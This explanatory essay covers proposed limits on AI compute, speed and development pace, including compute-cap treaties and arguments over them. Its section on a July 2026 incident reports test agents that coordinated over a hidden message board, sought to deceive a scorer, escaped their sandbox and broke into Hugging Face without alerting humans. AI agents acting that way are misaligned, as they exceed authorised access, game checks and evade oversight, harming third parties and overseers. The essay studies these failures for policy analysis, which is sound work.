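# Limiting the power and speed of general-purpose AI systems, whatever task they are given

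## What is limited: capability, running speed and pace of development

General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that can do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The same program can translate a contract, explain a medical result and write software. Many rules for AI cover what people use it for. Others would limit how capable the system itself may become, how fast it may run, and how soon its developers may follow it with something more capable, whatever task it is given. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed hard caps on the computation that goes into AI, to keep systems from becoming too powerful or too fast. In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most advanced models, published their own proposals.

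### Making and running a model

The core of such a system is a model, a neural network made up of layers of simple calculating units and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight or parameter. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters. Developers run a training program that adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network does well at a set task.

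A language model is trained to predict the next token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers can cut images and sound into tokens too. The network gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

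Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right.

Experts disagree about how much pre-training and post-training each contribute to what a model can do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes modern AI draws mostly on pre-training and that later techniques bring out what is already there. A strong version of that view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures, which show little difference in perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) between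 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the move to models that reason at length. Pre-training has since begun to improve again. A limit that covered only one of the two stages would have missed most of the progress in some years.

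Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Aguirre put it at about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the leading models of early 2025. He estimated that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, they would need around a billion years to match it. The total depends on what is counted. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include data preparation and later fine-tuning. When developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a shortcut called distillation, the total also includes the larger model's training.

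Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. A language model produces one token, adds it to the text so far and runs again for the next, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one. Reasoning systems deliberately use extra computation to solve harder problems. Before the final answer, they generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that may be many times longer than the answer.

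A trained model is a file of numbers, so a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once, each with everything the original learned in training. Developers also build other software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. When the added software lets a model plan, use tools such as a browser or a computer's command line, and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, the system is an AI agent.

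Alignment is the problem of getting such an agent to do what people want. Aguirre distinguishes an agent that follows its user's orders to the letter from one that refuses orders that would harm others, and treats these as different kinds of alignment.

### Rules on use and rules on the system

The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches. Much of it classifies AI systems by what they are used for. Software that filters job applications or rates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, and its makers must meet strict requirements. A program that recommends films is not high-risk, even if it uses mostly the same technology.

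The same general-purpose model can be used to protect software or to attack it. Suppose a software company has an agent search its own code for security flaws. The agent reads the program, lists the likely weak points, tries each one and reports those it can exploit, and the company's engineers repair them. A criminal who wants to break into the company needs the same list. If he gives the same agent a copy of the program and asks for a working attack, only the instruction and the user change, while the weights, tools and chips stay the same. In one competition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

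Developers try to stop the second use by training models to refuse harmful requests and adding filters that block them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. But users can sometimes still get a harmful output by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and they can remove safeguards more easily when a developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

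A limit on the AI system itself is attractive because it doesn't depend on guessing the user's purpose, but it restricts legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. A law that kept agents below the skill needed to find serious security flaws would deny the tool to a company's engineers as well as to criminals, and it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

The EU AI Act also contains rules that apply to the model. *Recital 97* distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems for legal certainty. The definition is based on generality, so the model must be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, however its maker sells it. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply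 whatever the customer does with the model, but unlike the limits that Aguirre, OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind, they do not cap how capable it may be.

### Capability, running speed and pace of development

People who worry about the "power and speed" of AI may mean its capability, how fast it runs or how fast it is being developed. A rule can limit one of these without limiting the others.

Capability means which problems a system can solve, how reliably it solves them, and how long a task it can complete. It is hard to summarize in a single score because the same model may answer graduate-level science questions but fail at something a child finds easy.

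Running speed is how fast a finished system works. It can be measured in tokens per second, which is close to what a user sees, or in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is what the chips do. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 400 billion parameters and produces seven tokens per second, which Aguirre takes as about the speed of human thought, therefore runs at around 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. His own estimate for human speed, which he calls very rough, is far higher, at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. It rests on a figure of 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4, which would imply a model of some 280 trillion parameters. He also says the largest models have "up to trillions", so the estimate is probably much too high. Anyone who wanted to tie a speed limit to human speed would first have to resolve this discrepancy.

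FLOP/s also doesn't capture a difference that matters for supervising a system. A thousand copies running at seven tokens per second each do the same amount of arithmetic as a single copy running at seven thousand. Each of the thousand is slow enough to follow, like a worker in a large office, while the single fast copy gets through a human week of thought in about ten minutes.

Pace of development is how quickly more capable models follow one another. It describes an industry or a company over months and years, so it can't be measured on a single machine. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached so far. Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, used "pacing" as the general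 name for this kind of deliberate slowing.

A slow system can be very capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two models' answers to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube. A reasoning model used more time and computation to check a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and correctly chose the coffee bean. A fast system can also be weak. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was the company's first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. On today's chips it would generate text far faster than anyone could read, but it would still be a weak assistant.

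The pace of development can vary independently of capability and running speed. If every developer stopped training new models, better chips and more efficient software would keep making existing ones faster. Their capability could also grow, because engineers can give an old model better tools or let it reason for longer. Conversely, a company might release a stronger model every three months but run each one slowly.

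Capability, running speed and pace of development affect one another, most of all when AI systems do AI research. Faster and more numerous copies can run more experiments, which may bring the next model sooner, and that model may be better at research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the end point, which it calls recursive self-improvement, as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It says that Anthropic had not reached that point, though it was handing a growing share of its development work to AI. Using AI as an aid falls far short of full autonomy, in which no human takes part, and a rule designed for one may not suit the other.

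### Four kinds of limit

Proposals for limits on the system itself fall into four kinds:

- A compute cap prohibits anyone from using more than a stated amount of computation, usually in training a single model.
- A running-speed limit holds a finished system below a stated number of FLOP/s or tokens per second.
- A capability ceiling bars developers from going beyond a measured level of ability until they have met stated conditions, as Pachocki proposed in November 2026 according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).
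- A limit on the pace of development slows the succession of models, for example through a waiting period in which developers may not use a new model to build its successors; Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days to begin with, as the Spanish-language Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported.

A compute cap limits capability only indirectly, because a developer with better methods can get more capability from the same amount of compute. A capability ceiling is a direct limit, but it depends on a test that measures capability well. A ceiling alone would also let developers reach it as fast as they liked. A waiting period would delay them, but it wouldn't limit how capable their systems eventually become.

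Two other measures resemble caps. A reporting threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties begin, though development may continue. A pause temporarily stops some activity. Aguirre's plan for the United States combines all three. The government would first ask companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. The plan would prohibit models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP or run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s until an international agreement lifted the cap. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to be registered, but the cap would not prohibit it.

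A pause does not require a numerical limit. OpenAI voluntarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei wants the industry to move more slowly but considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If those negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as the United States could manage without falling behind.

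## Deciding whether a limit on the system itself is justified

The argument for limiting an AI system regardless of its use has four steps:

1. The task that people give an AI system does not reliably confine what it does.
2. A system that is capable or fast enough escapes human oversight.
3. Methods for keeping AI systems safe are improving more slowly than the systems' capability.
4. The system itself therefore has to be bounded, whatever its task.

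Critics dispute each premise. The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that a limit would prevent more harm than it causes.

### The assigned task and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

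OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from other systems. Each agent had to break into one target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

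On July 8, some of the stuck agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. They worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack.

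METR concluded that the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked more than they wanted to steal answers. An AI tool classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and judged this to be the main motive for about 60 and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts to be the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed days earlier.

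Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

A critic can object that the agents never stopped pursuing their task, since they attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to get a passing score. The remedy would be to set solvable tasks and reward agents for stopping when they get stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this view. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now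 training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely.

The instructions allowed the agents to use one flaw in one program, but they ended up controlling servers at another company. Some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn more about the scorer. Better tasks should make such behaviour rarer, but a developer that sets an enormous number of tasks can't be sure that all of them can be completed.

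### Limits or better containment

Much of what went wrong in July was a failure of containment. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do, and it wasn't running its monitors that read agents' chains of thought on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. Staff had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

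OpenAI could have corrected all of this without making its models less capable. But it had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service. Rebuilding it also erased an earlier message board, but the agents had a new one the day after testing resumed. A developer can rely less on a sandbox as its agents get better at finding security flaws, because the sandbox may contain some.

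Running large numbers of agents also means that a safeguard that works nearly every time may not be enough. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents that OpenAI had launched. If OpenAI's production safeguards had cut their number a hundredfold, seven would have remained, which is more than the two that made the decisive technical advances against Hugging Face. This calculation is crude, because those two drew on the work of many others and a smaller group might have achieved nothing.

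OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring, and says it will also slow capability development when its safeguards fall behind. One of the outside investigators thought the incident might be the last warning of its kind (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

The incident is better evidence for conditional limits than for a fixed cap on training compute. OpenAI describes the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, so a cap would have prevented the attack only if it ruled out models of that size. A rule against testing more capable agents until their sandbox and monitors had passed an independent check would have addressed the problem more directly. A limit on the computation one agent may spend on a task might have too, since OpenAI found that the agents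 behind the incident had used extremely large amounts of reasoning.

### Oversight of systems that people can't follow

The investigators also faced an oversight problem, because many of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. At seven tokens per second, Aguirre's figure for human speed, a person reading without a break would need more than eight days to read five million tokens and about 29 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

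METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. But they could not have finished in time without it.

The attack was also faster than the response. About 19 hours passed between the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials and the first access to files on its servers. OpenAI's security alert came eight days later.

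People already oversee many things that they can't follow step by step. Banks, for example, detect fraud without reading every payment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI in similar ways, including through audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving a program only the access it needs. Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind, under which staff are expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

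Such methods could have stopped the July attack, but they depend on recognising trouble when it appears. The agents in July described their plans openly in their chains of thought, which made monitoring easier. OpenAI says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, according to NDTV Profit. Monitoring can also be too slow if agents do serious damage before a person can assess an alert.

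### Whether alignment would be enough

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they said in the same essay that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its future.

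Whether the claim is right depends on the kind of alignment. A system that overrides people's orders for their own good is by definition outside their control, though they may be glad of the result. The harder case is a system that always obeys. Suppose a minister asks such a system how to rebuild a country's electricity grid, and it offers three plans that rest on engineering and economics no human has learned. She can choose a plan, ask questions and stop the work, and the system will answer truthfully. But everything she knows about the consequences comes from its summaries, so she lacks the knowledge to judge the plans herself.

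An AI system far more capable than any human would be harder to check than a surgeon, even if it were perfectly aligned and would warn its user when a plan conflicted with what she cares about. A patient can seek a second opinion from someone equally skilled, and courts and professional bodies can punish negligence. Only another AI system could give a competent second opinion on such a system's plans, and some of its decisions may have no short, accurate explanation. If businesses and governments that wait for human approval lose out to those that don't, many will stop waiting.

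Altman and Brockman's claim is therefore plausible but not established. They say only that such a system *may* be beyond control, and nobody has a perfectly aligned superhuman system on which to test this. The claim matters in practice because it changes what would justify lifting a limit. Better monitoring would justify lifting a limit based on the difficulty of monitoring, but might not justify lifting one based on the gap between human and machine understanding. Altman accordingly said that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow, and also as confidence in safety measures increases.

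Aguirre makes a fuller case against building superhuman general-purpose AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He argues first that nobody knows how to make such a system fully obedient or genuinely concerned for people. Almost any goal would also give it reasons to acquire resources, avoid being shut down and increase its abilities, much as pursuing profit can give a company reasons to seek political influence.

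He then argues that other serious dangers would remain even if alignment succeeded. Safeguards can stop a system from helping to build a bomb, but mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth in a few companies could follow from uses that everyone permits. A country that seemed close to controlling such a system might also provoke its rivals into sabotage or war. This part of his argument most directly supports limits that apply regardless of purpose, since a rule against misuse can't prevent harm from permitted uses.

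However, taxes, employment law and competition policy might deal with some of those harms without limiting the technology itself, though Aguirre doubts that regulation could do enough in time. His claim that superhuman AI would be "inherently uncontrollable" also goes further than his evidence. He cites tests in which current systems deceived their evaluators or tried to avoid oversight. These show that control can fail, but not that it must fail at every higher level of capability.

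Even if AI systems acquired a great deal of power, people would not necessarily lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales treats these as separate questions. He uses "power" to mean anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims, such as money or control of a useful technology. An AI system could have money without leaving people unable to govern themselves, so supporters of limits need to explain why AI systems gaining power would lead to people losing it.

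### Whether safety methods are keeping up

Some of the people building these systems say that safety is falling behind. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay warning that AI was becoming increasingly difficult to understand and control (Pachocki, 2026). Results from 2023 had convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime, and he feared that nobody was prepared for what would follow. He expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

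Aguirre suggests that the gap might widen because developers can train a more capable AI model without learning much about how it works, whereas engineers who build a better aeroplane usually come to understand flight better. Many companies hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next, but he objects that this assumes the current generation is already trustworthy. The investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example of this problem.

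The best counterargument also comes from the July incident. OpenAI already had monitors and production safeguards that would probably have prevented much of the damage, but it failed to use them. This suggests that the problem was more one of management than of science. However, the monitors may look more effective than they would have been at the time, because OpenAI improved them during its investigation on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

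Safety and capability have no common unit, so it is hard to say in general whether one is keeping up with the other. It is more practical to ask whether a developer can show that its safeguards are adequate for the next model before building it. In July, OpenAI could not have shown this even for the models it was already testing.

### The cost of a limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They mean one like electricity or the internet, whose effects can be large but arrive over decades, as people and organisations learn to use it. They say restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would reduce competition and create single points of failure. They prefer to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from problems, through measures such as stronger cyber defences and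 better incident reporting.

The Hugging Face incident gives this approach some support. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, six days before OpenAI's alert. But most of the agents had stopped running the day before, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, so the company's defences did not have to withstand the full attack to the end. The incident also shows a weakness in the argument from slow adoption, because a system inside a developer's data centre can cause harm even if society takes decades to adopt AI. The agents came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

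Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, doubted in August 2026 that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. Those drawbacks include losing whatever more capable systems would have achieved. Altman and Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported that they expect gains in science, medicine, business and cyber defence.

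A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without a limit and *q* the probability with one. Let *L* be the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the limit, including the benefits it delays or prevents. The limit is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that a one-year delay postpones a treatment that would have saved 100,000 people, and that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 80,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who take extinction seriously will accept large losses for a small reduction in risk. Critics can answer that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe that precisely, with or without a limit. If a limit weakens defenders or leaves less careful developers in the lead, it could even raise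 that probability, and it would then do harm however many lives are at stake.

Aguirre thinks society can keep most of AI's benefits by building what he calls Tool AI. These systems could be very capable but would lack the combination of autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence that worries him. They could still speed up medical research and improve education. How much would be lost depends on the task. A specialised system may be enough to predict how a drug binds to a protein, but finding and repairing flaws across a large body of unfamiliar software seems to need more of the autonomy and generality he wants to restrict.

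### When each conclusion follows

A ban on superhuman general-purpose AI is justified if its drawbacks are smaller than the harm it prevents, and if either nobody can align such systems or people would lose control of them even if they were aligned. Better sandboxes and monitors would not then be enough to justify lifting the ban. Aguirre leaves open building more powerful systems later, once people have the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

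The case for slower development rests on less drastic assumptions, namely that safeguards now lag behind capabilities and that extra time would help them catch up. The July incident supports the first assumption for at least one leading company. The second depends on how developers use the time. If they use it to prepare a larger jump in capability, the public waits longer for the benefits of AI and gets little safety in return.

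Opponents of any limit are right if containment and monitoring can improve along with capability, and if failures remain small enough to repair. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* took a similar view of AI roughly as capable as the systems of its time, and favoured minimal additional regulation for most uses and developers. Even if the technology is dangerous, opponents could be right if the limits governments can actually impose would not reduce the danger, for instance because they would bind only the more careful developers or countries.

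## Setting a cap on training computation

To stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it, a government has to limit something it can measure before training starts. Most proposals would limit training compute.

### Why computation stands in for capability

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, because it has to reserve the chips and pay for them. Capability would be more natural to limit, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say they would prefer to do that in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. The institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, and by the time its developer finds out,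 the model may already be dangerous.

Tests of finished models for dangerous abilities also miss the kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy for risk.

Training a frontier model also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count and monitor. A ban on a particular algorithm would be much harder to check, since the algorithm may take only a few pages to describe.

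More computation also tends to produce better models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described scaling laws, regular patterns in which a language model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Companies use these laws, along with experiments on small models, to forecast how well a large model will predict text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a post explaining the treaty's numbers, warns that better text prediction does not translate neatly into real-world abilities. The scaling laws also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same. They therefore work reasonably well for comparing two models that one company builds in the same way in the same year, but poorly for models built several years apart.

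### Estimating the computation in a training run

For language models, a common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Of the six operations per parameter, two go into predicting each token and about four into working out how each weight should change.

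Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To train on the same text under a legal cap of 10^24 FLOP, the company would have to shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters.

The formula works well for pre-training but leaves out some of the computation used in reinforcement learning, where the model also generates the answers that the training program rewards or penalises. A legal cap therefore needs its own definition of what counts towards it. The treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

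The definition also has to account for numerical precision, because chips work faster with shorter, less exact numbers. A developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half of a 16-bit one. The treaty counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic would finish sooner but could not perform more operations under the cap.

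A developer could also get around a cap by training a model to just below the limit, saving it, and starting a second run from the saved copy. The EU AI Act avoids this by counting cumulative training compute. The treaty limits each run separately, so it relies more on inspectors noticing that several permitted runs add up to a prohibited one.

### The caps on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement. Four specify a cap on training compute, ranging from 10^24 FLOP in the treaty by Scher and colleagues to 10^27 FLOP in Aguirre's plan and in *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Three also set a lower level at which developers need a licence or must accept monitoring.

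The table compares these caps with the computation used to train two existing models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring from | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 20 times the cap | 500 times the cap |
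| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None stated | Twice the cap | 50 times the cap |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Allowed with a licence | Allowed with a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Allowed with a licence | Allowed with a licence |

The 10^25 figure is less firm than it looks in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent training beyond some critical threshold, but they mention 10^25 only as an example from other regulatory proposals, and as a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later paper's reading of it as a strict cap deserves some weight.

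Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times the 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP he estimated for the leading models of early 2025. Grok 4, released that summer, already used about half the amount allowed by the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If that pace continued, the largest training runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP in early 2026. Companies seldom publish these figures, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they did.

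Some proposals would let a single international institution train models above a limit that applies to everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, describes one by Miotti and Wasil in which only a multinational consortium could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Another, by Bilge, would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and add a second threshold at 2.5 × 10^25. People who want a ban have not agreed even roughly on where it should begin. Miotti's later cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than the limit for ordinary developers in the plan with Wasil.

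### The treaty with the lowest cap

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would all prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, and either of the two leading countries could veto its decisions.

Before starting a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to give the technical body its code, training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if they showed worrying abilities. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission.

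The technical body could allow larger runs for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions make the treaty somewhat less general than its numerical limits alone would be, because a model's purpose would still affect how much computation its developer could use.

The lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training targets models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many. Nobody could get all those copies back, so the treaty would let people keep using them but limit how much they could improve them. By the 6*ND estimate, the owner of a 400-billion-parameter model could train it on about 42 billion more tokens, roughly the text of 300,000 books, which is plenty for updating its knowledge or adapting it to a company's needs. This second cap may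 matter as much as the first, since much of the progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods and require inspections of larger groups of AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. One possible condition for lifting it is that researchers have built up a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

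Supporters of a cap cite arms control to show that countries have accepted numerical limits before, including limits below what they already had. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships to comply. However, kilotons and displacement measure the weapon itself, while FLOP measure only the computation used to train a model. A cap on FLOP therefore doesn't limit a model's capability as directly as a cap on kilotons limits the size of an explosion, because better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same 10^24 FLOP.

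### The reasons for a low number

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a threshold that allows the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. It argues for caution because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that can do AI research by itself. Setting the cap too low sacrifices a great deal of value, but the institute thinks setting it too high could lead to a disaster that people could not recover from.

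The institute did not consider the frontier models of late 2025 dangerous in this sense, but it thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI also planned to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system spread widely, a ban on AI research would become much harder to enforce.

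Governments would also need time to agree. The institute assumed that the treaty would take effect one to two years later, and that the computation needed for a given capability would keep falling in the meantime, by about a factor of three each year according to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model as capable as one that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. The institute describes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, as near the frontier. The cap would therefore probably still allow new models about as good as these.

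Uncertainty is a reason to choose a low cap, but not to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. The best evidence for the number is that developers have already trained models with somewhat more computation and people have used them without catastrophe. That evidence gets weaker as methods improve, and the institute admits that it would be gambling on 10^24 not being enough for a superintelligence. One commenter on its post thought 10^20 might be enough. A single chip of the kind companies use for training could do that much computation in little more than a day, so if the commenter is right, no enforceable compute cap would prevent superintelligence.

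### How many chips it takes

The treaty measures hardware in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At its peak, an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. In practice, chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of the peak, the time for a training run is

time in seconds = *C* ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 10^15).

| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
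|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

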